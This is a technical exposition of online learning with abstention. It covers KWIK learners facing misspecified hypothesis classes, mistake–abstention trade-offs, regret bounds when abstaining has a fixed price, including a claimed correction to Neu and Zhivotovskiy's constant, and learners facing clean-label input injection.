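Suppose the shelf in the threshold example holds every object weighing less than 500 except the one weighing 200, which is round and rolls off. It holds nothing weighing 500 or more. Point 200 therefore has label 0. Rule 500 gives it label 1 but is right about every other point, and no rule in the class fits all the labels.

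If the learner sees points 499 and 500 first, it abstains on both, and their labels eliminate every rule except rule 500. From then on it never abstains. It wrongly predicts label 1 whenever point 200 appears, and it never discovers the error because it sees labels only after abstaining.

The learner does worse if point 200 comes first. It abstains, sees label 0 and deletes rules 201 to 1,024, including rule 500. The surviving rules all give label 0 to every point from 200 up, so the learner is now wrong on all 299 points from 201 to 499. It never abstains on these points, so it makes a mistake every time the environment shows one.

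In the bar with two instigators, the version space never becomes empty, so the learner gets no warning that the target is outside the class. With numerical outputs, it sometimes becomes empty. For the earlier distance functions |x − c|, if the input 0 has output 5, then c is 5 or −5, and the learner expects the input 10 to have output 5 or 15. An output of 8 would rule out both values and prove that the target is outside the class. But if the output is 5, the learner settles on c = 5 and sees no more outputs, so it cannot discover errors on other inputs.

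Zhang and Chaudhuri's results for imperfect classes avoid this trap because their learner sees every label.

### A limited number of exceptions

Zhang and Chaudhuri assume that some rule in H matches the true labels on all but at most l inputs. They call this the *l-bias* assumption. The learner knows l but not which inputs are the exceptions, and it may make at most k mistakes.

Even a class with a single rule can then be hard to learn. Suppose the rule gives label 0 to everything and there are infinitely many possible inputs. Allowing up to l exceptions gives the earlier class in which at most l inputs have label 1, so a learner allowed fewer than l mistakes may have to abstain without limit. A KWIK learner would never abstain if there were no exceptions, but a single possible exception forces it to abstain on every new input.

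Zhang and Chaudhuri state this result for the one-rule class, but the argument works for any class on infinitely many inputs. The environment can pick any rule in the class and place the exceptions on inputs where the learner follows it. The argument needs infinitely many inputs because on a finite set a learner can limit its abstentions by memorizing labels. Randomising doesn't help either. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that if the learner's expected number of mistakes must stay at or below some k < l, the environment can make its expected number of abstentions arbitrarily high.

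Some infinite classes require even more mistakes. Suppose each rule in H gives label 1 to at most d inputs, so H has Littlestone dimension d. With l exceptions, up to l + d inputs can have label 1, and the learner cannot tell which of them are exceptions. Zhang and Chaudhuri conclude that a learner allowed fewer than l + d mistakes may have to abstain an unlimited number of times.

Some infinite classes are easier. On the earlier class with Littlestone dimension 6, where five inputs can have any labels, the same strategy makes at most l + 1 mistakes, rather than l + 6.

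### How many abstentions a larger budget saves

For finite classes, l mistakes are also enough to bound the number of abstentions. The learner runs SOA.DK, the optimal algorithm from the previous section, on the class of all rules that differ from a rule in H on at most l inputs. This enlarged class is usually infinite, so Zhang and Chaudhuri count label sequences instead of rules.

To force t mistakes and abstentions on a learner allowed k mistakes, the environment needs a strategy with at least 1 + t + C(t, 2) + … + C(t, k + 1) possible label sequences. In t rounds, at most l exceptions can occur in 1 + t + … + C(t, l) different patterns, and each pattern combines with each of the |H| rules to give one sequence. The environment can therefore succeed only if

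1 + t + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ |H| · (1 + t + … + C(t, l)).

If k is at least l, the left side grows faster with t than the right side, so the inequality fails beyond some t, and that t limits the total number of mistakes and abstentions. If k is less than l, the inequality holds for every t and gives no limit. From this count, Zhang and Chaudhuri derive the simpler bound

e(k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1−l)) for k ≥ l,

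where e ≈ 2.718. With l = 0, this is their earlier bound for a perfect class, apart from the factor e.

The table applies the inequality to the 1,024 thresholds. Weights can be any real number between 0 and 1,024, so there are infinitely many possible inputs. The row for zero exceptions contains the exact values from the previous section, and the other rows contain upper bounds.

| Possible exceptions (l) | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
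|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 44 | 18 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| 1 | no limit | 2,047 | 78 | 29 | 19 | 16 |
| 2 | no limit | no limit | 3,072 | 112 | 41 | 26 |

If the learner may make only as many mistakes as there are possible exceptions, the bound on "I don't know" answers is very large, but allowing one more mistake removes most of it. When there may be one exception, allowing two mistakes instead of one lowers the bound from 2,047 to 78. The simpler formula is much looser, giving 261 instead of 78.

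For an infinite class with Littlestone dimension d, the learner needs k ≥ l + d, and the bound becomes

(k + 1)·e^((2k+2)/(k+1−l−d)).

With d = 2 and l = 1, this is about 11,900 for a budget of three mistakes and 328 for a budget of five.

Under the l-bias assumption, each input still has the same label every time, so an exceptional input counts once toward l however often it appears. Zhang and Chaudhuri also cover labels that change between rounds, as long as some rule is wrong in at most l rounds. They attach the round number to each input, which makes every input new, and the same bounds apply.

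In all these results the learner has to know l in advance. If it sets l too low, it can detect the error because it sees every label. The analysis of SOA.DK shows that it makes at most k mistakes while some rule in the enlarged class still fits the labels it has stored. If it makes one more, its version space is empty, which means there are more than l exceptions.

### Approximately correct hypotheses

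For numerical outputs, it is often more natural to assume that some hypothesis is nearly right everywhere than that one is exactly right with a few exceptions. Balsubramani notes that the KWIK accuracy requirement makes no sense when the target is outside H, so it has to be relaxed. Szita and Szepesvári relaxed it in their *agnostic* version of KWIK, in which the target need not belong to H.

The learner knows a number Δ such that some hypothesis in H is within Δ of the true function. Its observations may be noisy, and its predictions are allowed to be less accurate. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) reports that the answers from Szita and Szepesvári's algorithms can be off by slightly more than 2Δ.

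Even without noise, a learner cannot promise an error of Δ. Suppose H contains the constant functions, the true function is the temperature at each point of a warehouse, and some constant is within half a degree of it everywhere, so Δ is half a degree. Suppose the learner sees 20 degrees every time it abstains. The temperature at a new point could still be 21, if the best constant is 20.5, or 19, if the best constant is 19.5, so any prediction there may be off by at least one degree, which is 2Δ. To guarantee a smaller error, the learner would have to abstain at every new point.

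For a finite class without noise, a small change to enumeration keeps every prediction within 2Δ of the truth. The learner keeps the hypotheses that are within Δ of every output it has seen. If their predictions for a new input span at most 2Δ, it predicts the midpoint, and otherwise it abstains. The best hypothesis is always within Δ of the truth, so it is never deleted. Its prediction is at most Δ from the midpoint, so the midpoint is at most 2Δ from the truth. After an abstention, the learner sees the output and keeps only the hypotheses within Δ of it. Their predictions span at most 2Δ, so the learner must have deleted at least one hypothesis. It therefore abstains at most |H| − 1 times, as in the exact case.

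Infinite classes can become far harder to learn when no hypothesis is exactly right. If the target is exactly linear in d numbers and outputs are noise-free, a learner needs to abstain at most d times. Suppose instead that the target is only within Δ of a linear function. The environment shows vectors of length 1 whose pairwise dot products all lie between −1/2 and 1/2, and it reveals an output of 0 whenever the learner abstains. Let x be the next such vector. The linear function with weights 2Δ·x gives 2Δ on x and between −Δ and Δ on all the earlier vectors, so it is within Δ of every revealed 0. The true output on x could therefore be as high as 3Δ or, by symmetry, as low as −3Δ.

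A learner that guarantees an error below 3Δ must therefore abstain on every one of these vectors. Their number can grow exponentially with d. If we choose vectors at random with coordinates ±1/√d, Hoeffding's inequality shows that some set of at least e^(d/16) vectors has the required dot products. For d = 200, that means more than 268,000 abstentions, compared with 200 for an exactly linear target. This is consistent with the slowdown that Szita and Szepesvári found. They also show that an efficient learner of this kind still leads to an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm.

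This relaxation does not help when there are only two labels. A prediction of 0 or 1 is either exactly right or off by 1, so a hypothesis that is wrong on even one input has Δ = 1, and a guarantee of error at most 2Δ then allows any prediction.

### Comparison with a rule that abstains

The learners above abstain to gather information and are supposed to stop abstaining once they have enough. If an input's label varies from one occurrence to the next, any fixed answer will sometimes be wrong, however much information the learner has, and the best policy may be to always abstain on that input.

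Gangrade and colleagues study this situation for devices such as smart speakers. A speaker can classify a request with its own small model or send it to an accurate model on a server, which takes time and battery power. Sending the request counts as abstaining, and the device receives the right label only when it abstains. This feedback is the same as in KWIK and the opposite of that in the model of Cortes and colleagues.

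The hypotheses here are *selective classifiers*, which can themselves answer ⊥. The class contains N of them, including one that always abstains. After T rounds, the learner is compared with whichever classifier abstained least often among those that made no mistakes. Such a competitor always exists, because the classifier that always abstains never errs. The learner is judged on its number of mistakes and its *excess abstentions*, which is how many more times it abstained than the competitor.

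Their algorithm, the *versioned uniform explorer* (VUE), has one parameter p, the rate at which it checks its own answers. In each round:

1. It collects the answers of all classifiers that it has not yet seen make a mistake.
2. If the answers are all the same, it gives that answer.
3. If they differ, it abstains with probability p, sees the label, and deletes every classifier that predicted a different label.
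4. Otherwise it gives any of the labels proposed by the surviving classifiers.

VUE never deletes the classifier that always abstains, so the remaining classifiers can agree only on ⊥. Whenever VUE is about to predict a label, it therefore abstains instead with probability p and sees the true label. This prevents it from becoming permanently certain and getting stuck, as the learner in the shelf example did.

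The algorithm abstains at most about pT more times than the competitor. The competitor makes no mistakes, so it is never deleted. When the algorithm abstains without tossing a coin, all the surviving classifiers abstain, including the competitor, so only the random checks can add abstentions.

Each time VUE makes a mistake, at least one surviving classifier is wrong too. A classifier that is wrong in a round disagrees with the competitor, so the algorithm tosses its coin and catches the error with probability p. On average, each classifier therefore contributes to fewer than 1/p mistakes before the algorithm deletes it, and VUE makes fewer than N/p mistakes in total with N classifiers. With ten classifiers, a million rounds and p = 1%, that is fewer than 1,000 mistakes and about 10,000 excess abstentions. Neither argument requires random inputs or labels, so an adversary may choose both in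 response to the learner's earlier answers.

The theorem gives bounds that hold with probability at least 1 − δ for any p below one half:

- at most 9N·ln(2N/δ)/p mistakes;
- at most pT + √(2p(1−p)T·ln(2/δ)) + 2·ln(2/δ) excess abstentions.

Setting p = √(N/T) makes both numbers of order √(NT), up to logarithms. For ten classifiers and a million rounds, p is about 0.3%, and the average numbers of mistakes and excess abstentions are each at most about 3,200. The theorem's bound on mistakes with δ = 0.05 is much weaker, about 170,000, because of its constant and logarithm.

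Changing p trades mistakes against excess abstentions. If the number of mistakes grows like T^μ, the number of excess abstentions grows like T^(1−μ), up to logarithms. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no learner can improve how this trade-off depends on T, even if the input-label pairs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. In particular, a learner whose number of mistakes stays bounded as T grows must have excess abstentions that grow almost in proportion to T. The KWIK guarantee of no mistakes and a fixed cap on abstentions is therefore impossible here, even relative to a competitor that may also abstain.

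The abstention guarantee is fragile because it compares the learner only with classifiers that make no mistakes. Suppose that, over a million rounds, one classifier answers every request and is wrong once, while the best classifier without a mistake abstains in half the rounds. The learner can then abstain 500,000 times and still meet its guarantee.

The guarantee also depends on which abstaining rules the class contains. In the shelf example, every threshold rule makes a mistake somewhere. If H contains only the thresholds and the classifier that always abstains, the competitor may therefore be the one that always abstains. We could add classifiers that follow a threshold rule but abstain on one interval of points. The ideal one for this shelf follows rule 500 and abstains only on point 200. But the 1,023 points allow about 357 million such classifiers, and VUE's mistake bound grows in proportion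 to N, so it guarantees nothing over a million rounds. Gangrade and colleagues also describe algorithms whose bounds grow only with the logarithm of N, which is about 20 here. If the inputs and labels are independent draws from a fixed distribution, these algorithms keep the same dependence on T. Against an adversary that reacts to the learner, their dependence on T is worse.

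## Fast rates when each abstention has a fixed price

Gangrade and colleagues compare their learner with classifiers that may also abstain, and the learner's mistakes and excess abstentions together grow at least like √T. Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, proved that regret stays below a constant, however long the run lasts, if only the learner may abstain, each abstention has a fixed price below half that of a mistake, and the learner sees every label. They do not assume that any hypothesis is always right.

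### The protocol

In each round, N experts each predict 0 or 1. The learner sees their predictions and answers 0, 1 or ⊥, and then the environment reveals the label. The learner's loss is 1 for a mistake and c for an abstention, where c is below one half. The environment may be an adversary that knows the learner's algorithm but not the outcomes of its random choices. Regret uses the learner's expected loss over those choices.

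The learner has to randomise even though it can abstain. Suppose one expert always says 0, the other always says 1, and the learner is deterministic. The adversary makes every prediction wrong and reveals the label 1 after every abstention. If the learner abstains k times in T rounds, it loses ck + T − k. The second expert errs only when the learner predicts, so it errs at most T − k times. Exactly one expert errs in each round, so the better one errs at most T/2 times. The regret is therefore at least cT/2 for every k, which is 200,000 when c = 0.4 and T is a million.

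### Abstaining instead of tossing a coin

The algorithm builds on a standard method called *exponential weights*, which gives each expert the weight e^(−η·mistakes), where η is a fixed learning rate. With η = 0.8, each mistake cuts an expert's weight to 45% of what it was. Let q be the share of the total weight behind the less popular label. The learner abstains with probability 2q and otherwise predicts the more popular label.

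The standard method never abstains and follows an expert drawn at random according to the weights. If 70% of the weight is behind label 1, it predicts 1 with probability 70% and 0 with probability 30%. This is equivalent to tossing a fair coin 60% of the time and predicting 1 the other 40%. The coin toss has an expected loss of 1/2 whatever the true label is. Neu and Zhivotovskiy replace it with an abstention, which has loss c. This lowers the expected loss by 2q(1/2 − c) = (1 − 2c)q, where q is the weight behind the less favored label (30% here).

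Let r be the share of the weight on experts that are wrong in a given round. The standard method's expected loss is r. With abstention it is

g(r) = r − (1 − 2c)·min(r, 1 − r).

### Why the horizon drops out

The proof tracks the total weight of all experts, which starts at N. In a round where a share r of the weight is wrong, that share shrinks by the factor e^(−η), so the total is multiplied by 1 − r(1 − e^(−η)). The *mix loss* expresses this factor as a loss:

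m(r) = −(1/η)·ln(1 − r(1 − e^(−η))).

After T rounds, the total weight is N·e^(−η·S), where S is the sum of the mix losses. It is at least the best expert's weight, e^(−ηL), where L is the number of mistakes that expert makes. Taking logarithms gives S ≤ L + (ln N)/η. If the learner's expected loss never exceeds the mix loss, its regret is at most (ln N)/η.

Without abstention the learner cannot meet this condition. Its loss r is a straight line from 0 to 1, while m(r) is a convex curve with the same endpoints that lies up to η/8 below the line. The learner's loss may exceed m(r) by that much in every round, so its regret bound is ln N/η + ηT/8. The best choice of η gives √(T ln N/2), which is 1,517 for 100 experts and a million rounds.

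With abstention, the loss g(r) is a line with a corner. It rises from 0 to c at r = 1/2 and then more steeply to 1. If η is small enough, the bent line fits entirely below the curve. Because the curve is convex, it is enough to compare slopes at the two ends:

- at r = 0, (1 − e^(−η))/η must be at least 2c;
- at r = 1, (e^η − 1)/η must be at most 2(1 − c).

Both hold for η = 1 − 2c, so the regret is at most ln N/(1 − 2c). The learning rate no longer has to shrink as the number of rounds grows.

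Suppose a fair coin decides every label. All experts err about half the time, but after T rounds the luckiest of 100 may be ahead by up to √(2.3T) mistakes on average. A learner that must predict also errs half the time on average, so its expected regret equals this lead. A learner that abstains in every round at c = 0.49 loses 0.49 per round instead of an average of 0.5, so its expected regret is at most √(2.3T) − 0.01T. This bound peaks at about 58 after 5,800 rounds and is negative after 23,000.

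### The constant in the bound

The introduction to Neu and Zhivotovskiy's paper states the bound ln N/(1 − 2c), but their Corollary 2 halves it. According to the corollary, the regret is at most the smaller of

ln N/(2(1 − 2c)) and √(T ln N/2).

The second figure covers short runs and prices very close to one half, where the learner can use the standard learning rate. With 100 experts and a million rounds, it is smaller than the first only if c is above about 0.4992.

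The proof of the first figure has an error. It sets η = 2(1 − 2c) and assumes that (e^η − 1)/η is at most 1 + η/2, but the left side is larger for every positive η. The bent line therefore rises slightly above the curve near r = 1, and an adversary can exploit this. With 100 experts and c = 0.1, so that η = 1.6, the adversary can make exactly one expert right in each round, cycling through them in a fixed order. In every 100 rounds each expert errs 99 times, while the learner, which nearly always follows the majority, loses about 99.26. After a million rounds its regret is about 2,600, but the corollary's bound is 2.9.

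A different abstention rule restores the figure. The learner sets η = ln((1 − c)/c) and abstains with probability B·q, or with certainty if B·q exceeds 1, where

B = (1 − 2c) / (c(1 − c)·ln((1 − c)/c)).

B is close to 2 when c is just below one half and grows as abstaining becomes cheaper, to about 4 at c = 0.1. To check that the expected loss stays below the mix loss, write k for (1 − c)/c and x for q(k − 1). The condition then follows from ln(1 + x) ≤ x when the majority is wrong, and from x ≤ −k·ln(1 − x/k) when it is right. The regret is at most

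ln N / ln((1 − c)/c),

which never exceeds the figure in the corollary. The table gives the bounds for 100 experts. None of them depends on T.

| Abstention cost c | Original rule, η = 1 − 2c | Figure in Corollary 2 | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 230 | 115 | 115 |
| 0.4 | 23.0 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| 0.25 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

A discount of 0.01 on the price of a coin toss thus reduces the guarantee for a million rounds from 1,517 to 115.

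### The lower bound

For c between 1/4 and 1/2 and T ≥ 4 ln N, Neu and Zhivotovskiy prove that no learner can improve on the smaller of ln N/(1 − 2c) and √(T ln N) by more than a constant factor. They represent the two labels as −1/2 and +1/2 and an abstention as 0, and define the loss as the distance between answer and label, raised to the power log₂(1/c). A mistake is at distance 1 and has loss 1, while an abstention is at distance 1/2 and has loss c. The problem then becomes predicting a number under a curved loss, for which Audibert had proved a lower bound in 2009.

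Requiring c to be at least 1/4 keeps the exponent at 2 or below. Some such condition is necessary, because a learner that always abstains loses only cT, which is less than 1 when c is below 1/T, however many experts there are.

### More labels and infinite classes

With more than two labels, the learner abstains whenever no label has more than half the weight, because any prediction would then be wrong with probability at least one half. Neu and Zhivotovskiy obtain the same bound as for two labels.

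An infinite class is learnable in this model if its Littlestone dimension d is finite. On sequences of T rounds, (eT/d)^d experts are enough to imitate every rule in the class. Substituting this number for N gives a regret of order d·ln(eT/d)/(1 − 2c), which grows only logarithmically with T. For the earlier class in which at most three of infinitely many inputs have label 1, Corollary 2 gives a regret bound of about 26 at c = 0.1 over a million rounds, whereas a KWIK learner has no bound.

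Assigning a fixed loss c to each abstention does not help the learner when the threshold can be any real number between 0 and 1. If the bisecting adversary chooses each label by tossing a fair coin, the learner's expected loss is at least c in every round. Some threshold still labels every point correctly, so the expected regret over T rounds is at least cT.

### Prices that change

The price of an abstention may vary, for example if it depends on how busy a human reviewer is. A round in which the price is too close to one half for the current learning rate adds at most η/8 to the regret, as in the standard method. With prices c₁, c₂ and so on, the regret of the original rule is therefore at most

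ln N/η + (η/8)·(number of rounds with 1 − 2cₜ < η).

(In the paper, the condition is 2(1 − 2cₜ) < η, which contains the same error as Corollary 2.)

Suppose the price is one half in 10,000 of a million rounds and 0.1 in the others. With 100 experts, the best η gives a bound of 152, the value of √(T ln N/2) for a run of 10,000 rounds. If the prices are instead spread evenly between 0 and one half, the bound is about 262 and grows like the cube root of T. Neu and Zhivotovskiy cover intermediate cases with a parameter α between 0 and 1. They assume that the share of rounds with a price within x of one half is at most proportional to x^(α/(1−α)), and obtain regret of order

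(ln N)^(1/(2−α))·T^((1−α)/(2−α)).

This bound is the standard √(T ln N) for α = 0 and approaches ln N as α approaches 1. Even spacing corresponds to α = 1/2. A second version of the algorithm doesn't need to know the prices in advance. It counts the rounds in which the price was too high for its learning rate and lowers the rate accordingly. Its bound is within a constant factor of the bound for the best fixed learning rate, plus a term of order √(ln N).

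### Experts that may also abstain

The constant regret depends on comparing the learner with experts that must always predict. If an expert may abstain too, regret of order √T is unavoidable even when the learner sees every label. Suppose c = 0.49 and there are two experts, one that always predicts 0 and one that always abstains. The labels are independent draws, and label 1 has probability 0.4895 or 0.4905. Predicting 0 is better in the first case and abstaining is better in the second. The learner can estimate the probability from the labels, but after a million rounds the typical error of that estimate is still 0.0005, as large as the gap between either probability and c. Following the wrong expert throughout adds 0.0005 to the regret per round, or 500 over the million rounds.

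*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) shows the same for active learning, in which the learner chooses which labels to request. A learner that may abstain can get within ε of the error of the best classifier that must always predict, using a number of labels that grows only as a power of log(1/ε). To get within ε of the best classifier that may also abstain, it needs on the order of 1/ε² labels, even if there is only one possible input.

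Cortes and colleagues let the experts abstain and hide the label whenever the learner abstains. If the learner predicts, it can work out every expert's loss. If it abstains, it can work out only the losses of the experts that abstained, which are all c. Their algorithm, EXP3-ABS, draws an expert with probability proportional to its weight and follows it. It then divides each loss it observes by the probability of observing that loss. If the learner had a 20% chance of predicting, for instance, and does predict, the losses of the predicting experts count five times. This makes the estimated losses correct on average.

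For 100 experts and a million rounds, their bound, √(2(c² + 1)T ln K), falls only from about 3,380 at c = 0.49 to 3,050 at c = 0.1. In the model of Neu and Zhivotovskiy, the same change in c reduces the regret bound from 115 to 2.9. They wrote that it was unclear whether the techniques of Cortes and colleagues could give fast rates. The example with two experts shows that no technique can give fast rates when the experts are allowed to abstain.

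Cortes and colleagues also study the case where pairs of inputs and labels are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Averaging each expert's loss over the rounds in which the learner could observe it gives a biased estimate, because whether the learner sees a label depends on the input. An expert may look accurate because the learner observed its loss mostly on easy inputs. Their algorithm UCB-GT corrects for this bias, and it outperformed a simpler unbiased method in experiments on artificial and real data.

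In some applications the learner sees only the reward of the action it took, not what the other actions would have earned. *Bandits with Abstention under Expert Advice* (Pasteris, Rumi and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with an abstention that always earns zero and experts who can state how confident they are in their advice. By using the known reward of abstaining, its algorithm can guarantee a much higher total reward than EXP4, the classical algorithm for this kind of feedback.

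### Guarantees for a single run

The bound of Neu and Zhivotovskiy is an average over the learner's random choices, and they left open whether it also holds with high probability. van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi (2022), in *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning*, proved that it does. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of their algorithm is at most of order

(ln N + ln(1/δ))/(1 − 2c).

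The difficulty is that random deviations can accumulate to order √T over a long run. The proof compensates for them with a learning rate of half the largest permitted size, which leaves the expected loss somewhat below the mix loss. This margin is proportional to the abstention probability, and so is the bound on the variance of the loss, so the rounds with the most randomness also have the largest margin. For 100 experts, c = 0.49 and δ = 0.05, the constants put the bound at roughly 900. (The detailed theorem as printed leaves out the best expert's loss, which has to be added.)

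The algorithm comes from *Exploiting the Surrogate Gap in Online Multiclass Classification* (van der Hoeven, 2020). It keeps the abstention probability 2q but sets the learning rate with AdaHedge, a method that adapts it to the losses seen so far. Neither step uses the abstention loss c, so the learner does not need to know it. Van der Hoeven also applies the idea to learners that cannot abstain. His algorithm for this setting, Gaptron, guesses at random when it is uncertain, and the competitor is measured by a smoother loss that also penalises correct answers given with little confidence. The competitor's extra loss plays the same role as the discount on abstentions, and the regret again does not depend on T.

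None of these bounds limits how often the learner abstains. If two experts always disagree and the labels alternate between 0 and 1, their weights stay nearly equal and the learner of Neu and Zhivotovskiy abstains in almost every round at c = 0.49. *Logarithmic Regret from Sublinear Hints* (Bhaskara, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) shows that far fewer abstentions can be enough for logarithmic regret in a related problem. The learner picks a point in a ball of radius 1, the adversary picks a cost vector of length at most 1, and the loss is their dot product. An abstention gives a reward of α times the squared length of the cost vector. If all cost vectors have length 1, the learner abstains at most 20√T/α times on average, and its regret grows like log T. For α = 1/2 and a million rounds, it abstains at most 40,000 times on average and has a regret bound of about 1,200, compared with about 4,500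 for their algorithm without abstentions.

### When a mistake costs a thousand abstentions

The theorems set the cost of a mistake at 1. If a mistake costs M and an abstention costs a, dividing all losses by M gives the same problem with c = a/M, and multiplying the bound by M converts it back. The figure in Corollary 2 becomes

M·ln N / (2(1 − 2a/M)).

For 100 experts, M = 1,000 and a = 1, this is about 2,307, however many rounds there are. But it grows in proportion to M, reaching 2.3 million for M = 1,000,000. The adjusted rule has the bound M·ln N/ln(M/a − 1), which is 667 for M = 1,000 and about 333,000 for M = 1,000,000, so it grows only slightly more slowly than M.

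The adjusted rule improves on the original because it takes the price into account. When the less popular label has 10% of the weight, the original rule abstains with probability 20%, even if a mistake costs a thousand times as much as an abstention. At M = 1,000, the adjusted rule always abstains once that label's share exceeds 0.7%.

A regret bound of 667 also limits only the average, so it could stand for 667 abstentions or for a two-in-three chance of one mistake that costs 1,000. The high-probability bound does not rule out that mistake either, because it grows in proportion to M and is well above 1,000 here.

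A learner that always abstains never loses more than aT. With M = 1,000 and a = 1, this is a better guarantee than 667 for the first 667 rounds, and with M = 1,000,000 it is better for the first 333,000. It can remain better for the whole run if the experts are poor. Suppose M = 1,000 and the best expert errs once in 500 rounds. Over a million rounds that expert loses two million, and the regret bound allows the learner to lose that much too, while always abstaining loses one million. Adding an expert that always abstains would bring back regret of order √T. In this example, the bound of Cortes and colleagues, multiplied by M, is about three million, three times the loss from always abstaining.

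If one of the 100 experts is never wrong, enumeration loses at most 99, even when M is infinite and no mistakes are allowed. Neu and Zhivotovskiy's lower bound applies only when M is at most 4a, so it does not determine how fast the regret must grow when M is much larger.

The bound is meaningful only if M is finite, so losses with no upper limit require an additional restriction. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers losses that can grow without limit as inputs get further from the centre of the input space. The learner acts only inside a ball of trusted inputs and abstains outside it, for a loss of at most 1 per round. The ball's radius is ln T, so the largest possible loss inside it grows only logarithmically with T. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the share that falls outside the ball goes to zero as T grows, so the total loss from those abstentions grows more slowly than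 T. An adversary that chose every input could place them all outside the ball and make the learner abstain in every round.

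## Random streams with injected inputs

For thresholds between 0 and 1, a fixed penalty for abstaining does not protect the learner from the bisecting adversary, which chooses every input. In the 2023 model of Goel and colleagues, the adversary controls only some rounds. Mistakes count in every round, but abstentions don't count in the rounds the adversary controls.

### The protocol

Before the first round, the adversary picks a distribution over inputs and a target rule in H. In each round, it decides whether to inject an input of its choice. If it doesn't, the round is clean and the input is a fresh draw from the distribution. The adversary must decide before it sees the draw, but it may inject as often as it likes. The learner predicts or abstains and then sees the target's label for the input, so injected inputs are labeled correctly too.

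The learner never finds out which rounds were clean, so it knows how many mistakes it has made but not how many of its abstentions counted.

Blanchard and colleagues motivate these rules with processors that guess which branch a program will take and start work on it early, which wastes work if the guess is wrong. Abstaining means waiting until the program reaches the branch, as a simpler processor always does. On ordinary programs, waiting gives up a speed gain, so it counts as a loss. If an attacker has written the program to provoke wrong guesses, waiting only returns the processor to normal speed.

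### Learning without mistakes

With purely random inputs, a learner that must never be wrong abstains at most about S·(1 + ln T) times on average, where S is the star number. The same bound holds for the clean inputs when an adversary injects others. The injected inputs are labeled correctly, so they can only shrink the disagreement region, and a clean input whose label the other clean inputs already determine stays determined. For thresholds between 0 and 1, the earlier figure of about 29 abstentions in a million rounds still holds for the clean inputs, however many inputs the adversary injects.

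But most classes have an infinite star number. For example, suppose a chemical reaction works in at most two temperature ranges. The possible rules give label 1 to the points in up to two intervals on a line, and the class of these rules has VC dimension 4. A very short second interval could lie almost anywhere, so a learner that must never be wrong may have to abstain on every new input.

Goel and colleagues describe a learner that risks a few mistakes. If the nearest labelled inputs to the left and right of the new one have the same label, it predicts that label, and otherwise it abstains. It assumes label 0 beyond the outermost inputs. A wrong prediction reveals a new interval or a new gap, which adds two changes of label along the line. The target has at most four such changes, so the learner makes at most two mistakes.

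The learner abstains on a clean input only if no earlier clean input lies between that input and one of the four boundaries. Each boundary has at most one nearest clean input on either side, so at most eight of the first i clean inputs have no other clean input between them and a boundary. The i-th clean input is equally likely to be any of these i inputs, so the learner abstains on it with probability at most 8/i. Over a million rounds, the expected number of clean abstentions is therefore at most about 115.

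### When the learner knows the distribution

Goel and colleagues first assume that the learner knows the distribution of the clean inputs. Even then, the learner cannot replace H with a finite list of rules that come close to every rule in H on clean inputs and run the halving algorithm on the list, because the adversary can inject inputs on which the listed rules are wrong. This can leave no rule on the list that fits all the labels.

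They instead measure the learner's uncertainty with the *shattering probability* ρₖ(V), the probability that the version space V shatters k fresh draws from the clean distribution. For k = 1, this is the probability that a clean input falls in the disagreement region. It is zero when k exceeds the VC dimension d.

The learner starts at level k = d. For a new input x, let V₀ and V₁ be the sets of rules in V that label x as 0 and 1, respectively.

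1. If ρₖ(V₀) and ρₖ(V₁) are both at least 60% of ρₖ(V), the learner abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label with the larger of the two.
2. It deletes the rules that disagree with the true label.
3. When ρₖ of the remaining rules has fallen to T⁻ᵏ or below, it moves to level k − 1.
4. At level 1, it abstains on the whole disagreement region and makes no more mistakes.

Each mistake at level k cuts ρₖ to at most 60% of its value, so the learner makes at most about 2k·ln T mistakes there.

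To bound the clean abstentions, take k fresh draws. If V₀ or V₁ shatters them, so does V. If both do, V also shatters the larger set that includes x. Therefore

ρₖ(V₀) + ρₖ(V₁) ≤ ρₖ(V) + σₖ(x),

where σₖ(x) is the probability that V shatters x together with k fresh draws. The learner abstains only if the left side is at least 1.2·ρₖ(V), so σₖ(x) must be at least 0.2·ρₖ(V). If x is itself a clean draw, σₖ(x) is ρₖ₊₁(V) on average. By Markov's inequality, the learner then abstains with probability at most 5ρₖ₊₁(V)/ρₖ(V). At level k this is at most 5/T, because ρₖ₊₁ has already fallen to T⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ and ρₖ is still above T⁻ᵏ. Each level therefore adds at most five expected clean abstentions.

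The learner makes on the order of d²·log T mistakes and abstains on at most 6d clean inputs in expectation. For d = 10 and a million rounds, d²·ln T is about 1,380 and 6d is 60. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects inaccuracies in the 2023 proofs.

### One potential for all levels

The factor d² arises because the learner starts a new count of mistakes at every level. Goel and colleagues conjectured that the dependence on d should be linear. In 2026, Blanchard and colleagues proved this by combining all levels into one quantity, the *weighted shattering potential*

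Θ(V) = 1 + β·ρ₁(V) + β²·ρ₂(V) + … + β^d·ρ_d(V),

where β > 0 is a parameter. Their learner abstains if Θ(V₀) and Θ(V₁) both exceed three quarters of Θ(V), and otherwise predicts the label with the larger potential. It updates the version space only after a mistake.

The potential starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, because the target always survives. Each mistake cuts it to at most three quarters of its value, so the number of mistakes is at most

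d·ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3).

The bound on abstentions comes from multiplying the inequality for level k by βᵏ and adding up all levels. For a clean x, the extra term βᵏ·σₖ(x) averages βᵏ·ρₖ₊₁(V), which is 1/β times the next term of the potential, so the extra terms sum to at most Θ(V)/β on average. The learner abstains only if this sum exceeds Θ(V)/2, which has probability at most 2/β for a clean input. The expected number of clean abstentions over T rounds is therefore at most 2T/β.

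With d = 10, T = 1 million rounds and β = T, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and, on average, at most two clean abstentions. With β = 1,000, the bounds are 240 mistakes and 2,000 clean abstentions. With β = 100 million, they are 640 and 0.02, so the chance of even one clean abstention is at most 2%. The bound on mistakes holds in every run, and the adversary may react to everything that has happened so far.

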